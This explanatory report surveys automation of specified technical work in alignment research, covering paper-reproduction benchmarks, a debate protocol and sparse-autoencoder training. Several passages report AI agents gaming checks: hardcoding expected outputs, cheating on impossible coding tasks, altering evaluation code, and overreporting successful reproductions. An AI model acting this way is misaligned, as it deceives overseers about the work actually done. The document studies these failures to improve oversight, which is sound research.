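# Automating specified technical work in alignment research: implementing methods, running evaluations and proving lemmas

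## What counts as specified technical execution

AI alignment research looks for ways to make advanced AI systems act reliably as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour, roughly as defined in the UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most of the work lies between experiment and theory, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. People on the experimental side spend much of the day programming. They train or modify a model, test how it behaves, fix the code and run the test again. People on the theoretical side prove theorems and build mathematical frameworks, often about systems that do not exist yet. Both groups also read papers, attend meetings and write up results. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement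 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists typical projects such as running experiments on debate between models, or building tools to measure how well new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) work.

Specified technical execution is research work in which researchers settle the goal, the method and the parameters before the work starts, then write the code, start the run and collect the numbers, or fill in the steps of a proof. This work can still be hard. 80,000 Hours reports that Google DeepMind's safety team once gave applicants for its research engineer role a rough test of fit, which was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Labs have aimed to automate alignment research since at least July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment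 researcher".

### Basic terms

An **agent** is a language model that works in a loop, writing and running code, reading the result and going on to the next step without a person directing each one. For example, an agent asked to plot a training curve might find the log file, write a plotting script, fix any errors and save the plot. The **scaffold** is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to work in. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is an example. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's test score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

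A **specification** is a written statement of what to do, such as a paper's method section, a list of settings, a protocol or a proof strategy. A short example is "Train for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and report the final loss." Specifications often have gaps that their writers did not notice. Anthropic describes a case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computing tasks. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify a file path, and the tests look for the script at one particular path, an agent can fail even though its script is correct.

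A **verifier** is whatever decides whether the output is right. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the examples of an answer key for a competition maths problem and a set of test cases for a program. A verifier can also be a person, or a second model acting as judge. According to Anthropic, code is fast and cheap but tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. A model judge can handle open-ended output but needs calibration against human graders, who set the standard but are slow and expensive. The verifier also has to check the right evidence. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked the flight, but only the airline's database shows whether a reservation exists.

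An **evaluation**, or eval, is a standard set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure a model's abilities or behaviour. A small eval might consist of two hundred questions that tempt a model to flatter its user, scored by the share it answers honestly. A **held-out test** uses data or tasks that the agent never sees while it works, so it can show afterwards whether a gain is real, much as an exam uses new questions instead of repeating the homework.

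**Hill-climbing** means trying many variations and keeping whatever raises a fixed score. Google's AlphaEvolve system uses it on puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Wei observes that overfitting doesn't matter in such a puzzle, because the goal is to solve only that one problem. In alignment research, a solution usually has to work on new cases too. A lie detector that an agent has tuned to score well on one set of conversations is of little use if it fails on the next set.

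**Reward hacking** is raising a score without doing what the score stands for. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests may write the expected outputs straight into the code. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this pattern alongside copying the reference solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers agents that come across a weakness in a parser, metadata file or benchmark script during normal work and then exploit it. One way to measure reward hacking is to set tasks that can't be passed honestly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their specifications, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Anthropic figure that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on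 impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default.

An agent can produce a wrong score without trying to game it. *Automating AI safety*, a list of project ideas for research with coding agents, reports that agents sometimes change evaluation code while fixing an ordinary error, such as an array of the wrong shape, and accidentally raise or lower the score.

### Africa's four kinds of work

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) sorts research tasks into four categories. David Demitri Africa, now a research scientist at the alignment nonprofit Resolution, wrote it as a strategy note for a team deciding whom to hire and what to fund. It draws on benchmark scores and conversations with people in the field, and its categories are best read as a working tool.

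Specified technical execution covers implementing a method from a paper, running an experiment with clearly defined parameters, processing data, and proving a lemma (a small result on the way to a larger one) when the proof strategy is clear. Africa's first example from alignment is training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many, on a specific layer with given settings. The others are running a suite of benchmarks on a new model and implementing a protocol for AI control or for debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge. Africa expected AI to do nearly all such work within six to twelve months.

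In open-ended technical work the field and its general methods are familiar, and the researcher has to find the route. Somebody looks for a new proof strategy, designs an algorithm or carries a known technique into a new setting. Africa's alignment examples include

- working out what an SAE feature represents;
- designing a new eval for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text);
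- proving a new property of a debate protocol under changed assumptions;
- searching a training run for sudden transitions that matter for alignment.

Formalization turns a vague concern into a precise question. One such concern is "deceptive alignment", which means roughly that a model behaves well in training while holding other aims. Formalizing it means defining it exactly enough that somebody could write an eval for it and be confident that the eval tests the right thing. Africa also lists two other questions: what it means for one model to "align" its successor, worked out to the level of pseudocode, and whether a model's "persona" is an attractor in a dynamical system, a latent factor or a cluster of activations. He thinks most of his team's research agendas are stuck at the formalization stage, and notes that three of the five explicitly lack the right crisp questions. AI can propose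 twenty formalizations, but in Africa's view a person still has to judge which of them captures the concern.

Successfully formalizing a problem creates specified work. The result is often a benchmark, which the AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes as a translation of abstract problems into measurable tasks. Once the benchmark exists, anyone can assign an agent to run it.

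Strategic judgment is a research lead's work of deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing, what the field should concentrate on, and how to revise their view of the risks as results come in. Africa's examples from alignment are weighing pieces of evidence to assess how trustworthy a model is, and judging whether a proposed scheme for automated alignment would work under conditions where it would be useful. He suspects AI will automate this kind of work last.

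People who use agents every day were already dividing work in a similar way before Africa wrote. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate tasks that were well defined and easy to check, and to keep high-level design and decisions involving "taste" for themselves. Many said the boundary kept changing, and the models they were using are now more than a year old. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) describes the same sort of task, such as rewriting old Fortran software in a modern language, as suitable for an agent to work on for days with only occasional oversight.

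### One task in four versions

The same piece of research can fall into any of the four categories, depending on how much somebody has decided beforehand. Suppose a team is interested in layer 12 of a language model.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 12 of a model with given settings is specified execution. The instructions fix the model, the input text, the number of features, how strongly training favours few active features, the learning rate and the length of the run. The team can then measure how closely the SAE reproduces the original activations and how many features it uses at a time. A second team with the same settings should get similar numbers.

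*Interpret a feature that the SAE finds.* Suppose a feature activates on passages in which somebody lies. It may represent lying, but it may also represent fiction, courtroom testimony or just the word "claimed". The researcher has to think of these alternatives, write passages that distinguish them, and decide when the evidence is good enough. The tools are standard, but nobody has written down the steps, so the work is open-ended.

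Defining what "a deceptive feature" would mean is a formalization task. The phrase could refer to a feature that is active when the model reads about deception, when it writes something false, or when it misleads a user on purpose. Perhaps a feature should count only if switching it off makes the model more honest. Each definition may pick out a different feature from the same SAE. More training runs cannot settle which definition captures the original worry, because that depends on what people were worried about.

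Deciding whether SAEs deserve funding requires strategic judgment. The answer depends on what else the money could buy, whether a cheaper method would work as well, and whether findings on today's models will hold for later ones. Results from the other three versions of the task are all relevant, but two well-informed people could read all of them and still disagree.

### Five properties

Africa holds that five properties of a task determine how quickly AI automates it.

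1. **Cheap checking.** A set of test cases can give a verdict on a program in seconds. To find out whether a new diet is healthy takes years, in an example from Wei.
2. **Clear specification.** Anthropic offers a usable standard for eval tasks: two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes.
3. **Fast, tight feedback.** A programmer sees within minutes that a training run has gone wrong, and can connect the failure to a recent change. The director of a research programme may wait years and never learn which decision mattered.
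4. **Plentiful training data.** The internet is full of ordinary machine learning code. Code that uses specialised safety packages is much scarcer, as *Automating AI safety* notes.
5. **Few domains to combine.** A lemma may need one branch of mathematics. A judgment about which risks to prioritise draws on technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge at once.

Africa adds that the properties tend to occur together, and bases the four categories on that clustering. The layer-12 training job has at least four of the five properties (training data is the doubtful one), while the funding decision has hardly any. Wei also lists five properties, but they all concern the verifier: whether people agree on what a good solution is, how fast a check runs, how many checks can run at once, how closely the verdict tracks quality, and whether it can rank solutions by how good they are.

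### Judgment inside a specified task

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, instead place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria that experts agree on. The examples they give, proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment, overlap heavily with Africa's specified execution. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

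Their paper also makes it harder to treat specified execution as a separate category of work, because tasks that appear clearly defined contain many judgment calls about details. Their example is automated red teaming, in which agents search for ways to make another model misbehave. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read transcripts and how to present the results. Those choices affect larger questions, such as whether the experiment was valid.

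The layer-12 instruction has gaps of this kind. It may not specify whether to rescale the activations first, which positions in the text to sample, or what to do if the loss jumps. An agent will make each of these choices, and the two final numbers may not show what it chose. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to rule out in advance. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and saves it as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the file name.

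## Implementing a method from its written description

Turning a published method into a working program takes five steps: listing what the paper requires, filling in what it leaves out, building the software environment, running the experiment and comparing the result with the reported number. Several benchmarks measure how well agents do this, and they differ mainly in how many of the steps they leave to the agent.

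### From paper to working code

A paper's requirements are usually scattered. The core algorithm is in the method section, while learning rates, batch sizes and preprocessing choices tend to be in appendix tables. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-Bench*, split 30 machine learning papers into separate requirements for the code and found 22 to 94 per paper. In a pilot study, they had an agent reimplement an alignment paper on how a training method called direct preference optimization reduces toxic output. The agent's code used only 295 of the 1,199 prompts on which the paper measures toxicity, a kind of shortfall that doesn't make a program crash.

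Papers also leave things out. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed to know the computing time for each of 100 published experiments, but could read it directly from the paper in only 20 cases. For seven of the papers, the authors' released files gave a different setting from the paper. An agent that finds such a conflict has to choose one setting and should record which it used.

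The next step is to set up the environment, which includes the right library versions, the datasets, any model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and a machine with a suitable graphics processor (GPU). Code that ran on its authors' computers often fails on others. Salunkhe and colleagues used machines with a less common type of processor, and one agent failed on five papers because some packages had no ready-made version for that processor. A stronger agent met the same problem on another paper and compiled the missing package from its source code.

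A careful researcher then runs a very small version of the experiment to catch crashes, starts the full job and watches the logs.

The last step is to compare the result with the published one, allowing some tolerance because random seeds and hardware shift results a little. One target in RECLAIM is an accuracy of 79.42% at classifying satellite images, after tuning a vision model on 16 labelled examples per class. A faithful program might reach 78.9%, so the graders have to decide in advance whether that would count. If the result is far off, the code may be wrong, but the seed may also have been unlucky, or the published number may not be reproducible.

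### Rerunning released code

The easiest test starts from code that already works. In *CORE-Bench Hard*, the most difficult level of the CORE-Bench benchmark, an agent gets the code repository of a published paper. It must install the libraries, run the code and answer questions about the results, some of which it has to read off figures. The 45 original tasks come from computer science, social science and medicine.

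In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares agents, declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the group's own scaffold, but it scored 78% in a Claude Code run that the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent them. The group does not know why the difference was so large, but one of its guesses is that Anthropic had tuned the newer models to work well with Claude Code.

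Some of the remaining failures were grading errors. The group had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range predicted from those runs. Where the code gave the same result every time, the range shrank to a single value, and a difference in the last decimal place counted as a failure. The group regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped one whose dataset was no longer online, which brought the score to 95%. The run cost about $87 in model fees.

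*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a corrected version with 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and the next four missed one each.

The tasks behind these scores were favourable to agents. The group kept only repositories that ran in under 45 minutes, and it asked about particular results instead of whole papers. The tasks also come from Code Ocean, a platform where researchers package their code so that it will run elsewhere. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this favours projects that were already reproducible. CORE-Bench therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that agents can reliably rerun code that is in good order.

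### When the weights or the code are missing

RECLAIM, from September 2026, covers the less tidy cases. Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and sorted them by what their authors had released. For each paper, they chose one target number in advance, usually from the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. They set a tolerance for the result and a limit on GPU time. The agent received the paper, links to any released materials and the target.

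| What is available | What the agent has to do | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the authors' model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data only | Write the method from the paper | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

None of the four agents ran on a leading model. Two of them used Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, and the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. Each agent had one attempt per paper, in a simple scaffold. Given how much the scaffold mattered on CORE-Bench, the percentages are probably well below what the best systems could reach. The drop from the first row to the last is more informative. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, fell from 41% to 12% when it had to write the method itself.

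The verifier was another model, Claude Sonnet 5, instructed to distrust the agent's report. It traced each number back to the run that produced it and gave zero to any number copied from the paper. Human graders marked the same runs without seeing the verifier's scores. The verifier's verdicts on whether a run had reproduced its paper had an F1 score of 0.82 against the human verdicts (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect agreement).

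Checking the agents' claims with a grader was useful because the agents judged their own work badly. They reported 128 successful reproductions across 400 attempts, but the grader found only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 when the grader found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the grader found 27.

**Where the attempts failed.** The largest group of failures, 76 of the 400 attempts, had carried out the experiment faithfully and landed outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines, so some of the 76 may reflect random variation or a fault in the paper. The commonest errors that clearly belonged to the agents were

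- rebuilding the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers (63 attempts);
- running the wrong experiment (46);
- measuring the wrong released file, such as a different version of the model (38);
- failing before producing any number (31).

The first of these became rarer in the two stronger agents, and measuring the wrong file did not.

Agents ran the authors' own main script in 58 of the 73 successful attempts, but in only about half of the failed ones. When agents had to rebuild something, the successful ones checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before using GPU time on it.

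**Unused budgets.** Failed attempts used 29% of their allotted GPU time on average. All 400 attempts together used 1,888 of the 10,208 hours available on H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. On the papers with the largest budget, 96 hours, the agents used about 6% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. The agents stopped because they believed they had finished or couldn't see how to go on, so more computing time would have made little difference. Salunkhe and colleagues note the same pattern in MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild whole programs, where 97.4% of runs ended before using half of their token budget.

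People also fail at this. In one long effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, a researcher tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162 (64%). The agents succeeded with 15%, but the papers in the human effort were older and the two success criteria differ.

Agents are more successful at writing code from a paper when the code is simpler. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the statistical analysis of 48 social science papers that people had already confirmed as reproducible. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the published ones over 85% of the time and fell within the published 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. A typical analysis fits a regression to an existing table of data and doesn't require hours of model training.

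A much larger exercise shows that the verdict can depend on who runs the test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce the papers of ICML 2026, another large conference. One reason, according to the agents' instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, is that many papers come without code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266, about 12%, and verified at least one claim in roughly half. Missing files and small-scale tests limited many of the attempts, so the 12% isn't a success rate for agents. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

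### PaperBench and the 93% score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024. The agent gets each paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities, but it never sees their code. It has to write a repository from scratch, with one script that regenerates the results. The graders copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there, so that they can tell computed results from numbers the agent typed in.

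Each paper has a rubric, a tree of requirements that the team wrote together with one of the paper's authors. The tips of the trees hold 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements of three types:

- *code*: the source code appears to implement some part of the method correctly;
- *execution*: the script actually ran that part;
- *result*: the output agrees with what the paper reports.

Every branch gets the weighted average of the items below it,

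$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of item $i$ and $w_i$ is the importance that the rubric's writers gave it. The score at the root of the tree is the score for the paper. A second model does the marking, since a human expert would need tens of hours per attempt.

The best agent in 2025, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, and allowed them to use AI assistants. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first because it could write a lot of code in an hour, but its score hardly changed after that. The people spent the first hours reading and overtook it after about a day.

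Starace and colleagues put the cost of a full PaperBench run with o1 at about $400 per paper, plus $66 for marking. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives about $832 for marking all 20 papers once with a newer judge. Because of this expense, PaperBench has a cheaper mode called Code-Dev, in which nobody runs the agent's code and the judge marks only the code requirements. These make up 44% of the total, and 36 of the 96 requirements for the paper on toxicity and direct preference optimization.

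The highest recent scores are for Code-Dev, in which a judge uses a detailed checklist to grade whether code looks right. The August 2026 model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, averaged over three runs of up to 12 hours. It also lists 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 64.8% for Qwen's previous model. About 16 months earlier, in 2025, o1 scored 43.4% with a different scaffold and judge.

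The right comparison for these figures is o1's 43.4%, because the 21.0% and the 41.4% come from the full test, in which the code also has to run and produce the right results. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on Code-Dev and on the full test. Their fitted line predicts that a model scoring 93% on Code-Dev would score about 47% on the full test, but they fitted it to scores from o1, a much weaker model, so the prediction could be badly off for this one.

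Other sciences provide better evidence of how 2026 models perform when graders run their code. In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) built 93 tasks from papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, and reran every submission from scratch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available marks on average, but it scored above 90% on a paper's rubric, which counted as a full reproduction, for only 13 papers (14%). Qwen3.8-Max earned 47% and fully reproduced 5.

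The ten agents did worst at the last step, comparing their results with the paper. On average, they scored 63% for setting up the scientific model, 62% for running it and 43% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. On one photonics task, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for the validation. These tasks depend on specialist simulators, so an agent that has mostly seen machine learning code may find them harder than an alignment experiment. But the agents often got a plausible simulation to run and then drew the wrong result from it, which can happen in any field.

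### Semantic drift

Hu and colleagues call this kind of failure **semantic drift**, where the code runs but silently departs from what the paper specifies. SA-Bench, published in August 2026, measures it requirement by requirement. Its 30 papers come from three machine learning conferences in 2025 and yield 1,491 requirements, which people checked by hand. A judge model, GPT-5.5, looks for the code that matches each requirement and, without running anything, scores the requirement 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A score of 0.75 means a minor deviation, 0.5 means a material step is missing, and 0.25 means the agent replaced the core mechanism with something different. A paper's score is the unweighted average of its requirement scores.

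The team tested four models in three scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with PaperCoder, a scaffold that plans the repository before writing it, averaging 0.301. The average across all twelve combinations was 0.221.

| Kind of drift | What departs from the paper | Average of all 12 | Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | A setting, threshold or layer size | 0.290 | 0.470 |
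| Method | A formula, loss function or algorithm step | 0.244 | 0.299 |
| Ordering | The sequence of stages | 0.190 | 0.226 |
| Protocol | A dataset, baseline, metric or comparison | 0.160 | 0.209 |

Nine of the twelve combinations scored highest on settings. The other three, which used GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better on formulas. Protocols came last, or tied for last, in eleven of the twelve. A setting is usually the easiest to get right because the agent can copy a single value from the page, whereas a formula takes a few lines of code and each symbol needs the right meaning. Agents still get some settings wrong. In one example, the paper gives a discount factor (how much a learning agent values later rewards) of 0.97, but the configuration file in the agent's repository has 0.99, a very common default.

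An experimental protocol involves several decisions. To reproduce one comparison, the agent has to load the right dataset, split it correctly, build each competing method, tune them all fairly and compute the same metric. An error in any of these invalidates the comparison. If there are eight such decisions and an agent has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it gets all eight right only 43% of the time. Papers also tend to spread the protocol across several sections and appendices, and to name standard baselines without defining them.

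The agents rarely overlooked a requirement altogether. Of the 7,034 requirements that scored zero, the agent had written code with a recognisable name that did something else for 41%, and only a placeholder for 16%. In 8% of cases, the agent needed a standard method or dataset that the paper mentions but doesn't explain.

Hu and colleagues partly blame the scaffolds. One of them, OpenHands, lets the agent run its code, read the error messages and try again, which works well for fixing bugs because a failed test indicates a real fault. In a reproduction, the wrong algorithm can run without any error, so the loop gives the agent no reason to recheck it. PaperCoder reads the paper more carefully at the start but never compares the finished code with it. PaperCoder raised weak models' scores considerably (GPT-4o rose from 0.081 to 0.197) but slightly lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

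### How 93% and 0.301 can both be true

Both numbers come from judges that read code without running it. Most of the gap between them probably comes from differences in the models and the time they had. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in SA-Bench, is older and weaker than the models at the top of Qwen's list. Hu and colleagues also ran it on five PaperBench papers in the code-only mode with a 15-minute time limit, and it scored between 0.12 and 0.60 on PaperBench's own rubric, far below the 93%.

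The agents also get different instructions. PaperBench's addendum fills many of the gaps in each paper, while an SA-Bench agent has only the paper. Starace and colleagues warned in 2025 that later models might have seen the papers' original code in training, since almost all of it is online. That risk is larger for a model from August 2026 than for the models they tested.

The grading rules also differ. PaperBench's judge marks each requirement as met or not met by the code, while SA-Bench's judge is told to prefer the lower score unless the concrete mechanism is visible in the code. Hu and colleagues checked 200 of the SA-Bench judge's scores by hand and agreed with 87%, so the low average isn't mainly due to marking errors.

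Even with equally strict judges, the way a benchmark divides work into requirements can change the score. One SA-Bench requirement covers the batch size, the number of training passes and three settings for generating images. An agent that gets four of the five right might earn 0.75 or 0.5 on that requirement, but a rubric that listed the five values separately would give it 0.8. PaperBench also weights its requirements by importance, whereas SA-Bench counts them equally.

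The two scores therefore aren't directly comparable. A current model that spends hours on a clarified paper can satisfy most of a detailed checklist for the code, while an older model working from the paper alone leaves many requirements unmet or only partly met. Neither judge runs the code, so the scores don't show whether the program would give the published result.

### Example: a debate protocol

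A debate protocol illustrates these problems in alignment research. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker model decides which answer is right. The hope is that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can recognise the better argument, so that people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Coding such a protocol is one of Africa's examples of specified execution.

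A full specification has to settle at least six things. The settings below are an illustration.

| Item | What the specification fixes | A detail that is easy to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Two copies of one model, each assigned an answer at random | Whether a debater may concede |
| Turns | Three rounds, with both speeches in a round written simultaneously, up to 150 words each | What happens to a speech that is too long |
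| Information | The debaters can read a story; the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the speeches | Whether the judge learns that a quotation from the story is false |
| Judge | A named smaller model with a fixed prompt, which gives a probability for each answer | Whether the probability is one the model writes out or one computed from its internal scores |
| Payoff | Each debater gains what the other loses | Whether a debater pays a penalty for false quotations |
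| Dataset | 500 reading questions with known answers, each run twice with the order of the answers swapped | Whether to remove questions that the judge can answer without any debate |

If the judge gives debater A's answer a probability of $p$, A's payoff is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ and B's is $\tfrac{1}{2} - p$, so the payoffs always sum to zero. At $p = 0.8$, for example, A gains 0.3 and B loses 0.3.

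An agent can write this program quickly, and a researcher can test much of it in minutes without calling a real model. With dummy debaters that return fixed text, the researcher can check that the payoffs sum to zero, that the story never appears in the judge's prompt, and that neither debater sees the other's speech from the current round. The researcher can also write these checks before the agent starts.

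Without such checks, all four kinds of drift can occur in a program that runs without errors. The agent might allow 1,500 words instead of 150. It might reward the debaters based on the judge's final choice instead of the judge's probability. If it generates the speeches one after the other and passes the first to the second debater, only the second debater can reply to the other's speech. It might also leave out the baseline in which the judge answers without a debate. A reader then couldn't tell from an accuracy of 75% whether the debate helped, because the judge might have scored 75% anyway.

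The most misleading mistake would be to accidentally include the story in the judge's prompt. The judge would then answer more questions correctly, and the protocol would appear to work better than it does. No error message would appear, and a researcher hoping for a good result might not look for the cause.

Getting debate *training* to work is a different sort of task. Here the team uses the payoffs for reinforcement learning: it runs many debates and adjusts the debaters so that speeches like the winning ones become more likely. Africa treats this as open-ended work and cites Google DeepMind's debate research as an example. In March 2026, he said this research was going slowly even though the teams were very strong and had access to automation. He said the teams ran into problems that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose verdicts were too correlated, and needed benchmarks and datasets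 to improve the method. His account draws on conversations and gives no experimental results, but the technical reasons he offers apply to any team.

One reason is that a debate has several turns, and each speech changes what the next one has to answer. A debater may argue well in the first round and still lose because of a blunder in the third. The reward is also sparse. In the protocol above, a debater writes up to 450 words and gets a single number, which doesn't show which sentences affected it. The judge that gives the reward also makes mistakes, so if a confident falsehood persuades it, training makes such falsehoods more common.

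These problems make failures hard to diagnose. If the judge's accuracy doesn't rise after a week of training, the code may contain a bug, the learning rate may be wrong, the questions may be too easy, the judge may be too weak to follow the arguments, or debate may not help on this kind of question. An agent can test each explanation, but somebody has to decide which to test first and how much computing time to spend on it. A specification can set the learning rate and the number of debates per update, but nobody knows which values will lead to honest debaters winning until the training has worked.

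## Training sparse autoencoders with given settings

Training SAEs is one of the clearest cases of specified execution in alignment research. Researchers have published settings that work on several families of language model, an agent can copy them, and a few standard measurements show whether the run succeeded. Debate training doesn't have a recipe like this yet.

### What an SAE computes

When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Researchers would like to identify which concepts the vector contains. This is difficult because models seem to store many more concepts than the vector has dimensions, as directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo superposition by rewriting the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

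Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the standard equations. For an activation vector $a$, the encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero.

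In a TopK SAE, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest readings and sets the rest to zero. If the readings are 0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4 and 0.9, and $k$ is 2, the SAE keeps 3.1 and 1.4. A common variant, BatchTopK, applies the rule to a whole batch of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and $k = 64$, it keeps the 64,000 largest readings, so it can use more than 64 features for a complicated token and fewer for a simple one.

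Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(f) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and TopK SAEs omit it because the TopK rule already limits how many features are active. The third is for dead features, which never activate and so get no training signal from the other terms. It trains them to reconstruct the error that the active features leave.

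### One complete specification

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an ordinary SAE as the baseline for a new method. The settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 large |
| Activations | The vector entering layer 20, with 1,280 numbers per token |
| Width | 20,480 features |
| Sparsity rule | BatchTopK with $k = 64$ |
| Loss | Squared reconstruction error plus an auxiliary loss for dead features |
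| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.0003 |
| Training text | 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens |

An agent also needs a batch size, a learning rate schedule and a random seed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train their own SAEs with batches of 1,024 and lower the learning rate steadily to zero over the last third of training.

Four checks show whether the run worked.

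- **Reconstruction error.** Levinson's baseline had an error of 0.097. Raw errors depend on the scale of the activations, so researchers often report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations.
- **Active features per token.** The average should be 64. BatchTopK enforces this during training, so any other number points to a bug.
- **Dead features.** The agent runs the SAE on fresh data, perhaps a million samples, and counts the features that never activate. If there are many, much of the dictionary is wasted.
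- **The model's loss with the reconstruction substituted.** The agent runs the language model with $\hat{a}$ in place of $a$ and measures how much worse it predicts text. GPT-2 large's loss rose by 0.087 nats from a baseline of 3.47, or 2.5%. In other words, it gave the correct next token about 8% less probability on (geometric) average.

These checks catch broken training but not every case of semantic drift. An agent that used the vector leaving layer 20 instead of the one entering it could pass all four.

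Two runs with the same settings should give similar numbers on these checks, even though they learn rather different features. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), found that runs of the same SAE with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. So a team that reruns the specification can confirm that the training worked, but it can't expect to find a particular feature again.

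### Claude on SynthSAEBench

Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model uses, and a low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore generate artificial activations from a known list of features. Their SynthSAEBench has 16,384 true features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and every sample is a weighted sum of the active ones (34 on average). As one would expect in language, some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some are active only when a more general feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAE has only 4,096 features, because SAEs for real models are probably also too small to hold every concept. Training on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

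There are two main scores. For F1, each SAE feature serves as a detector of the true feature it matches best. The second score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures whether the directions are right. It pairs SAE features one-to-one with true features and averages the absolute cosine similarity of each pair:

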